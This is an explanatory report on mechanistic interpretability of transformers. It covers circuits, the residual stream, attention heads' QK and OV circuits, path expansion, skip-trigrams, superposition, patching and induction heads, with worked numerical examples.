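# Transformer circuits: how they explain information flow, and whether inspection tools can find new ones

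## What a circuit is, and the parts of a transformer it is made of

A transformer circuit is a set of connected parts inside a language model that together carry out a particular computation, such as choosing between "is" and "are" or supplying the name of a company's owner. Transformers are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until it predicts text well. Those numbers determine the steps the network follows to produce an answer, and engineers do not program the steps themselves. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out these steps after training, and the circuit is one of its main units of explanation.

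Most of this research concerns decoder-only transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models. These transformers take in text and predict what comes next, one token at a time.

### One sentence through a transformer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete factual statements. One of its examples is "Beats Music is owned by", for which the right continuation is "Apple". The text is first split into a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An unusual name can take up several tokens. For example, "Pietro Mennea" splits into Piet, ro, Men and nea. For simplicity, we will treat each of the five words in "Beats Music is owned by" as one token.

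For each token, the model looks up an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). This gives five vectors, one per position, and each layer in turn updates them. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

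Each layer adds two things. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to later ones. At the position of "by", a head computes how much weight to give each position up to and including its own, mixes the information from those positions in these proportions, and adds the result to the stream at "by". A layer has many heads, all working in parallel. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function (these numbers are the layer's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. Heads are therefore the only parts through which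 "Beats Music" can affect what happens at "by".

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. If the model gets the fact right, "Apple" has the highest probability.

Geva and colleagues worked out the steps in between. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the stream at the subject's last token, here "Music". Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the final position. In the upper layers, attention heads carry the matching attribute from the subject's position to the final position. To check what the early layers add, the team converted the vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores, as if it came from the model's last layer. For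 the subject "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. The extraction step appeared in about 70% of predictions, so the account is incomplete even for simple facts.

### Weights and activations

The matrices are weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. The version of GPT-2 in the factual study has 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all of which are weights of this kind. The vectors are activations, the numbers a model computes at one layer and token position while it processes an input. Replacing Beats Music with another company in the prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

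In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah likens the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of its memory while it runs. Anyone who reverse engineers ordinary software needs to understand both. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x stands for, which ultimately depends on how the program uses it. The analogy also points to a difficulty for any method that only reads activations, because a snapshot of a program's memory shows the values in it but not which instructions put them there.

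### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable property of the input or output. It is the nearest thing in a neural network to a variable in software. For example, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found features in a small language model, Pythia-70M, that detect whether the main subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The model needs this information to continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". If such a feature has direction $w_1$, the further the activation extends along $w_1$, the more strongly the feature is active. When several features are active at once, their contributions add up to $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$, where each $f$ is the strength of the corresponding feature.

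The term "feature" has proved hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that a model learns but people don't yet understand. Elhage and colleagues settled for properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

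Many neurons in real models respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. Positive values stand for feature A and negative values for feature B, so +3 means A at strength 3 and −2 means B at strength 2. The ReLU, a function common in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero, recovers A from the number and B from its negative. When both features are active, their values are added together, so A at 3 and B at 2 give +1, which looks like a weak A and no B. This error is called interference, and it matters little if the two features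 rarely occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that as the features become rarer, the ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

Networks learn arrangements like this in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, a network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. These are toy networks, and researchers still dispute how much of the disorder in real models is due to superposition.

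### Ablation and patching

A model may contain a feature without using it. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers interfere with a run and see how the output changes, if at all.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. It can also remove a connection. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. This is evidence that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject does.

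Ablation is not very selective. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry the information that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and damage to any of these may prevent the model from answering "Rome". Patching is more selective because it replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the output of one MLP layer with the saved version, and compare the scores of "Paris" and "Rome", repeating this for every layer. If the score of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that layer's output carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching only traces the difference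 between the two prompts, so if the saved run had been "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same experiment would have located where the model represents the language of the prompt.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, treats a shift towards the saved run's answer as a sign that the activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the new context. The shift does not show whether the activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. If activations from a run on random words replace the normal output of either the head or the neuron, the model no longer answers "Prize", so both are necessary. A second test starts from the random words and restores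 normal activations one at a time. Only restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, because restoring the head supplies "Nobel" but not "Peace". Someone who ran only this second test would overlook the head.

More generally, changing one place at a time misses effects that appear only when two places change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measures this limitation in idealised networks. When the places are connected in the simplest way, patching them one at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a defined class of possible interactions between two places, or 71.4% among five places.

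### From image models to transformers

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers then at OpenAI, set out the circuits programme for image models before it was applied to language. Its main example was InceptionV1. It made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The paper described all three as speculative and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

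Their best evidence for circuits came from curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. The strong positive weights from an early, crude curve detector to a later one for the same angle are arranged along a curve, so the later neuron responds when the earlier one detects a matching piece of edge at each point. The weights from early detectors for the opposite angle are negative. The team then set the weights by hand to follow this explanation, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the trained ones. Few claims about language models have been put through such a demanding test.

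They acknowledged that their evidence for universality was only anecdotal. Curve detectors and a few other low-level features appeared repeatedly in different image models. Researchers have since studied universality in language models, mostly treating it as a yes-or-no question. *What, Where, and How* (2026) argues from work on code models that it is several questions with different answers.

Image models at the time had no attention heads, so the method needed new mathematics to handle transformers. Elhage and colleagues developed it in *A Mathematical Framework*, starting with models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) write in *Circuit Tracing* that their team at Anthropic has since worked in two steps, first identifying features and then describing the circuits through which they interact.

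The definition of a circuit has stayed basically the same through these changes. *Zoom In* defines it as a subgraph of the network, with neurons or directions as nodes and the weights between them as edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write the whole model as a graph $G = (N, E)$. A node in $N$ is a component, such as one attention head or one MLP layer, and an edge in $E$ is a direct causal path from one component to another. A circuit is a subgraph $C = (N_C, E_C)$, with $N_C \subseteq N$ and $E_C \subseteq E$, that is responsible for a task. Any handful of components and connections makes a subgraph, but calling one a circuit claims that it carries out a particular computation, and that claim can be false. The task is defined more loosely, as a human concept such as addition, and in practice it is represented by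 a set of example prompts.

### What "new" can mean

A report of a new circuit may describe a known mechanism found in another model. For example, researchers found curve detectors in the image model InceptionV1 and later in VGG19. Such findings bear on universality, and they are comparatively easy to make because the searcher already knows what to look for.

In other cases, researchers find a new mechanism for a familiar behaviour. They already knew that language models complete factual sentences, and earlier work had placed the facts mainly in the middle MLP layers. Geva and colleagues gave a new account of the process, involving early enrichment and extraction by attention heads. More such mechanisms probably remain to be found, even in well-studied tasks. Rai and colleagues made variants of four standard tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and looked for a circuit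 on each variant in three models. When they tested pairs of circuits on each other's variants, both circuits still worked in only 43 of 136 pairs.

The hardest mechanism to find is one for a behaviour that nobody had asked about, because a search that begins with a task and a set of prompts needs somebody to choose the task. Marks and colleagues complain that earlier methods that worked with fine-grained units "demand that researchers begin with the answer". They used a clustering procedure to pick out thousands of behaviours automatically, then computed a circuit for each. This does not establish whether a person looking at one of those circuits learns something about the model that nobody knew.

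This report addresses two questions. The first is how much circuits explain about the movement of information through a transformer, between layers and between tokens. The second is whether the tools that turn activations into readable words and sentences can reveal a circuit nobody has described, or whether they only show what a model represents, so that people must still choose the behaviour and find the parts that produce it by other means.

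## How attention heads move information between tokens

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage and colleagues, gives the standard mathematical account of how information moves between layers and between tokens. It rewrites the transformer's equations without changing what they compute. The new form would be very slow to run, but it shows which parts of the model can affect which others, and by how much.

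### The residual stream as a running sum

Adding up the attention outputs $a$ and MLP outputs $m$ of all $L$ layers gives the final vector at position $i$:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $x_i^0$ is the token's embedding. The logits are this vector multiplied by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so every component makes its own direct contribution to the score of every token. For "Beats Music is owned by", the score of "Apple" is one number from the embedding of "by", plus one number from each head and each MLP layer at that position. A component can also affect the score indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

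The same property connects any two layers. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix $W_I$, and writes to it by multiplying its activations by an output matrix $W_O$. Layer 20 therefore receives, among other inputs, the activations of layer 3 multiplied by $W_I^{20}W_O^{3}$. Elhage and colleagues call this matrix product the virtual weights between the two layers. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 adds (2, 0, 1) to a three-dimensional stream for each unit of its activation, and a neuron in layer 20 reads the stream with weights (1, 5, −1). The virtual weight between them is 2×1 + 0×5 + 1×(−1) = 1, so one more unit of activation in the early neuron adds 1 to the input of the later one. If the later neuron had weights (0, 5, 0), the virtual weight would be zero and the early neuron would have no direct effect on it. The sixteen layers in between do not enter the calculation because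 they only add terms to the stream.

The stream is crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and as many again have yet to read from it. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading information and writing its negative. The stream's individual numbers also have no meaning of their own, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get exactly the same model. For these reasons, the team preferred to study the virtual weights rather than the contents of the stream. The tools that turn activations into words, which later sections discuss, mostly study the contents.

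Some recent models no longer use a plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models with a stream several times wider than the vector each layer takes in. Each layer reads a mixture of parallel streams, and a further matrix mixes the streams between layers. DeepSeek-AI's *mHC* (2025), which introduced this version of the design, requires the entries in every row and column of the mixing matrix to add up to 1, because unconstrained mixing made training severely unstable. Another design, Attention Residuals, gives each layer a weighted average of earlier outputs. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets it out, the input to layer $l$ is

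$$\mathbf{a}_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $\mathbf{v}_0$ is the embedding, the other $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights $\alpha$ depend on those outputs. The algebra of virtual weights survives in both designs, with one complication. The direct connection between two layers is now the usual matrix product multiplied by a number, which is $\alpha_{l,i}$ in Attention Residuals and comes from the mixing matrices in DeepSeek's design. Since $\alpha$ changes with the input, researchers can no longer work out the strength of a connection from the weights alone.

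### Heads as separate, additive parts

Descriptions of the transformer usually present the heads of a layer as a single block. Each head produces a short result vector, the layer stacks these vectors into a long one, and a large output matrix multiplies the stack. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a layer had 12 heads with 64 numbers each, which makes a stack of 768. If one cuts the output matrix into 12 blocks, one for each head, the multiplication becomes a sum:

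$$\left[W_O^{1},\, W_O^{2},\, \dots\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

Each head therefore adds its own term to the stream. The heads in a layer all read the same input, so none of them can influence another in that layer. This makes a single head a reasonable node in a circuit diagram, and it lets an ablation remove one head without affecting the others in that layer.

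### Where to look and what to move

A head has four weight matrices. Two of them, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how much attention each position pays to each earlier one. The head multiplies the vector at the destination position $i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each source position $j$ by $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$:

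$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

These weights make up the attention pattern. (Elhage and colleagues omit the standard division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ from their equations.) The score depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is called the QK circuit. Doubling one matrix and halving the other would change the queries and keys but not the scores.

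The other two matrices determine what moves. The head multiplies each source vector by $W_V$ to get a value, averages the values in the proportions given by $A$, and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Together, these steps add the following to the stream at position $i$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit. It transforms every source vector in the same way, regardless of which position is attending or how large the attention weight is. *RoVE* (2026) points out that this is still true with rotary position embeddings, a common method of encoding word order. Rotary embeddings make the attention pattern depend on the distance between two tokens, so a head can take more from nearby tokens than from distant ones, but it applies the same fixed OV matrix to both.

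Both products are large matrices of low rank, so they respond to only a few of the directions available to them. With a 768-dimensional stream and a 64-dimensional head, $W_V$ compresses 768 numbers into 64, and $W_O$ expands these back to 768. The product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because $W_O$ cannot recover what $W_V$ discards. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) states the general bound that the rank cannot exceed the head's dimension, which is smaller than the stream's. This head therefore moves nothing from at least 704 of the 768 independent directions in the source vector, and it writes to a space of at most 64 dimensions. The QK circuit has low rank for the same reason. Two heads can share a stream with little interference if they use different parts of it.

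### A worked example

Take the text "Behind the Louvre in", to be continued with "Paris", and a head at the position of "in". Suppose that the scores for the three earlier tokens are 0, 0 and 4, and ignore the attention that "in" pays to itself. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^4 \approx 54.6$, the three exponentials add up to 56.6, and the weights are

$$\frac{1}{56.6} \approx 0.02, \qquad \frac{1}{56.6} \approx 0.02, \qquad \frac{54.6}{56.6} \approx 0.96$$

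Now suppose that the stream has only three dimensions. The first records how strongly a token is associated with France, the second how common the word is, and the third how strongly the stream favours "Paris" as the next token. Let the vectors be (1, 2, 0) for "Behind", (0, 4, 0) for "the" and (3, 1, 0) for "Louvre". The head has just one dimension of its own. Its $W_V$ picks out the first number, and its $W_O$ writes twice that number into the third place:

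$$W_O W_V = \begin{bmatrix}0\\0\\2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0 & 0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Applied to the three vectors, this matrix gives (0, 0, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 6). Weighted by attention, they add up to

$$0.02\,(0,0,2) + 0.02\,(0,0,0) + 0.96\,(0,0,6) = (0,0,5.8)$$

If the stream at "in" held (0, 3, 0) before, it now holds (0, 3, 5.8), which makes "Paris" more likely. The head has both moved the information and changed it, from an association with France at one position to a prediction at another. It did not move the second number of each source vector, because it cannot read that number.

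A head can give a token a high attention weight and still move little information from it. If the first number for "Louvre" were 0, the head would still give it 96% of its attention but would write only 0.04. Similarly, when no token matches what a trained head responds to, the head often gives much of its attention to a default position, commonly the first token, whose value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

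### Zero layers and one layer

The simplest transformer has no layers. It looks up each token's embedding with the matrix $W_E$ and converts it into logits with $W_U$, so the whole model is $T = W_U W_E$. Since no information moves between positions, the model can at most learn bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Adding one attention layer, still without an MLP, gives the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed most fully. Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$, as a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere, so that its embedding is $W_E t_j$. The stream at position $i$ is the embedding plus the outputs of the heads, and multiplying by $W_U$ gives

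$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\left(W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, W_E t_j\right)$$

Here $W_{OV}^h$ is the product $W_O W_V$ for head $h$. Multiplying out the bracket turns this into a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output scores:

$$\text{logits}_i = \underbrace{W_U W_E\, t_i}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\underbrace{W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j}_{\text{path through head } h}$$

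This step is called path expansion. For all positions at once, the usual notation is

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\right)$$

The matrix to the left of each $\otimes$ mixes information across positions, and the matrix to the right acts on the vector at each position. When the left matrix is $\mathrm{Id}$, the identity matrix, no information moves between positions. A model with 12 heads has 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for each head. The direct path is the same as the zero-layer model, and it can contribute only to bigram statistics.

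The expansion is exact, except that the equations omit normalisation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds terms for position to the same decomposition and uses it to construct formal proofs about the performance of one-layer, single-head models.

### Skip-trigrams

Each head's path begins and ends in the vocabulary, so people can look up the entries of its matrices by token. The matrix $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, where $W_{QK}^h$ is the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, scores every pair of destination and source tokens. The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ shows how attending to each source token changes the score of each possible next token. Together, the two matrices describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A makes C more or less likely to follow the current token B.

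"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes patterns in which an attention head uses an earlier token and the current token to predict the next one. In one example from a trained model, "Israel" followed later by "K" makes "nes" more likely, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset and the model splits that word into pieces. Most heads in the paper's one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the score of a token that has already appeared. Some heads can also copy a word that is split into tokens differently the second time. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, and these heads attend from "R" to an earlier whole "Ralph" and predict "alph".

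With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so the team used eigenvalues to identify copying heads automatically. If $M$ is the expanded OV matrix and $Mv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ positive, then $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens that raises its own score. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common. Heads that copy should have mostly positive ones, and 10 of the 12 heads in one model did. The eigenvalues take little compute to find because $M$ has low rank, and its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a 64-by-64 matrix. The test is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens the head attends to, but its results agreed with the team's inspection of the matrices by hand.

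The expansion also predicts mistakes. Suppose that a head helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", say with a weight of 0.9, and its OV circuit's output for "keep" adds 3 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay" before attention weighting. After "in", the head therefore adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay", because the OV circuit's output depends only on the source token. The same happens after "at", so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the expanded weights. These are among the few cases in which researchers have identified a flaw in a language model directly from its weights.

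Two heads together can avoid the error that one head cannot. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, researchers trained one-layer toy models on skip-trigrams that shared a source token but needed different outputs. When these outnumbered the heads, the models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. The researchers did not understand the algorithm at first, but *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explains it for a model with two heads. In the "keep" example, one head attends from the current token to itself and predicts "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", whether or not "keep" came earlier. The other head attends to "keep" if it is present, and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, this head attends to the current token and writes the negative of the first head's prediction, which cancels it. Trained models do not divide the work so neatly, and each head handles some of the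 skip-trigrams. Examining either head alone would give the wrong idea of what the pair does.

This algorithm relies on competition for attention, which a table of skip-trigrams leaves out. The softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. In the Louvre example, raising the score of "the" from 0 to 4 would cut the weight on "Louvre" from 0.96 to about 0.5, even though the vector and score for "Louvre" stay the same. The head would then write 3.0 instead of 5.8.

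Because tokens compete for a head's attention, a one-layer model can compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Suppose a text contains "red" or "blue", then "up" or "down", then an equals sign, and the correct answer is "yes" for red and up or for blue and down, and "no" otherwise. In a sum of skip-trigrams, each word changes the lead of "yes" over "no" by a fixed amount. The two "yes" cases together contain each of the four words once, as do the two "no" cases, so the leads in each pair must add up to the same total. But correct answers require a positive total for the "yes" cases and a negative total for the "no" cases. Two attention heads can solve the problem. One attends to "blue" when it is present and writes nothing, and otherwise attends to "up" or "down" and writes the answer that is right for "red". The other attends to "red" when it is present and writes nothing, and otherwise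 writes the answer that is right for "blue" in the same way.

Training can produce heads of this kind. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model that receives two numbers from 1 to 4 and outputs the token assigned to that pair, which it gets right in every case. One head attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the other head uses the reverse order. Given 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which it would do only if there were no 2, so it raises the scores of pairs that contain a 3 but no 2. The second attends to 4, which it would do only if there were no 1, so it raises the scores of pairs that contain a 4 but no 1. Only the pair of 3 and 4 is raised by both heads.

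Elhage and colleagues overstated how well they understood their one-layer models. They wrote that they understood them in the way one might understand a giant linear regression or a large database. They thought no algorithmic mystery remained, although there was far too much detail for anyone to keep in mind. They noted that the softmax compares all the source tokens, but they did not pursue the consequences. The equations are exact, but the tables of skip-trigrams read from them are approximate, and their accuracy depends on which tokens tend to occur together.

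### Freezing the attention patterns

The comparison with linear regression does hold once the attention patterns are fixed. To fix them, researchers run the model on a text, record every head's pattern, and then run the model again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. Again leaving normalisation aside, the softmax is the only nonlinear step in an attention-only model, so fixing the patterns makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, for any number of layers. Each path contributes a definite amount, and the amounts add up to the model's actual output.

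In the Louvre example, with the weights fixed at 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, doubling the first number for "Louvre" from 3 to 6 raises what the head writes from 5.8 to 11.6. In an ordinary run, the same change could also alter the key for "Louvre", and with it the weights. A calculation with frozen attention patterns misses this effect, so it can explain what the model did with the information it attended to, but not why the model attended to it. Researchers still accept this limitation in attribution graphs, a later method for tracing one answer through a large model, which freezes attention patterns to make the interactions between features linear. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the omitted attentional computation as a problem.

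*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate to each attention head, which multiplies the head's result by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. This consistently improved performance. In an ordinary head, $W_V$ and $W_O$ merge into a single linear map, but the gate puts a nonlinear step between them, so a single OV matrix no longer describes what the head moves. To get a linear model, researchers have to freeze the gates as well as the attention patterns.

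### What the framework left out

The largest omission was the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Path expansion stops at an MLP because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. It does work up to that point. In a one-layer model, the input to the neurons is

$$W_I W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_I W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

which has the same form as the equation for the logits, with the neurons' input weights $W_I$ in place of $W_U$. It shows which tokens excite a neuron directly and which do so through each head. After the last MLP layer, the path from a neuron to the logits is linear again. Researchers could therefore fit neurons into the framework if they knew what the neurons represented, but Elhage and colleagues had little success in interpreting them individually. They thought that the share of a normal model they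 could understand without the MLPs was well below a third, since many heads interact with MLP layers.

Normalisation is a smaller problem. Before each layer reads the stream, the model subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Every step except the division is fixed, so researchers can absorb it into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the vector, so it rescales all the paths into a layer by a factor that differs from token to token. Paths into the same layer at the same position keep their relative sizes, but paths through different layers become hard to compare. In small models, researchers can keep normalisation in the equations. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a two-block transformer, which it describes as a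 graph with 23 edges.

Larger models are harder to analyze because the number of paths multiplies with each layer. With attention patterns held fixed, an attention-only model with two layers of 12 heads has 13 × 13 = 169 paths, because each path can go through any one head in a layer or bypass them all. Twelve such layers would have about 23 trillion paths. Some small models can still be fully analyzed. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) describes a one-layer model with two heads, trained on sentences that mention two people, where it has to name the one who receives something. The model answers every case correctly by combining the outputs of the two heads. But it learned only this task, whereas heads in a general language model serve many.

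Evidence from a larger model suggests that individual heads are not always the right parts to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. Each of the substitute's 100,000 units moves one kind of information and can draw on the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each unit to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active units to reproduce the layer equally well, and the units became harder to interpret. Other experiments suggested that some information is spread over heads in different layers. The researchers also found signs that where a head attends and what it moves are coupled. The QK and OV circuits are mathematically separable, but training adjusts them together, and studying them separately can hide their combined effect.

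Researchers disagree about which half of a head is harder to understand. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half and the QK circuit already legible, because anyone can plot an attention pattern and see where the head attends. Jermyn and colleagues think the largest remaining question is why models attend where they do. A plot shows only where, which is easier to determine. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, a plot may show a head attending to the correct option, but it doesn't show the reasoning that selected that option, which is the part that matters.

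Some attention behavior can be read from the weights of the first layer, where the stream contains only embeddings and every attention score comes directly from a pair of tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that researchers used the first layer's QK matrices in GPT-2 small to explain, without running the model, how it joins pieces of words together. From the second layer on, queries and keys also contain what earlier heads have written, so explaining an attention pattern requires explaining how heads combine.

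## How heads in different layers combine: the induction head

A head reads the stream through three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so a head in an earlier layer can affect it in three ways. Elhage and colleagues call these query, key and value composition, or Q-, K- and V-composition. The induction head, which repeats sequences that have already appeared in the text, usually depends on K-composition. Researchers found it by studying the weights and attention patterns of a very small model, without first choosing a behaviour to explain.

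### Query, key and value composition

Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, and suppose that the first layer has a single head, which adds $u_i$ to the stream there. A second-layer head then reads $e_i + u_i$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, its attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$(e_i+u_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j+u_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j$$

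The first term depends only on the two tokens, as in a one-layer model. The second comes from Q-composition, the third from K-composition, and the fourth from both at once.

K-composition lets a head attend to a source token based on that token's context, such as the word before it. A head in a one-layer model can use only the source token itself and its position. Q-composition lets the destination token's context influence attention too, so earlier text can change where the head attends from a given word. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 whose output changes a later head's query, steering that later head away from a name that has already occurred twice.

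V-composition changes what a head moves without changing its attention pattern. A first-layer head might copy the subject of a clause to the end of that clause, and a second-layer head might copy it from there into the next clause. If the two heads have attention patterns $A^1$ and $A^2$, the pair acts like an extra head with the pattern $A^2A^1$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Two layers of 12 heads each contain 24 ordinary heads and 144 possible virtual ones.

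### The induction head, step by step

Take the text "A B C A", where each letter stands for any token. An induction head predicts B, because B followed A last time. It needs help from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the stream. The position of B then carries the mark "preceded by A". At the final A, the induction head's query matches this mark:

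| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Matches the query at the final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

The induction head therefore attends to B, and its OV circuit raises the score of B as the next token. If the match gives B an attention score of 5 and the other three positions score 0, B receives $e^5/(e^5+3) \approx 0.98$ of the attention. In a text of 500 tokens, the same match would give B only 0.23 of the attention, so a head that works over long texts needs a much stronger match. Without the previous-token head, a query for A could match only the first A, and copying from there would predict A again.

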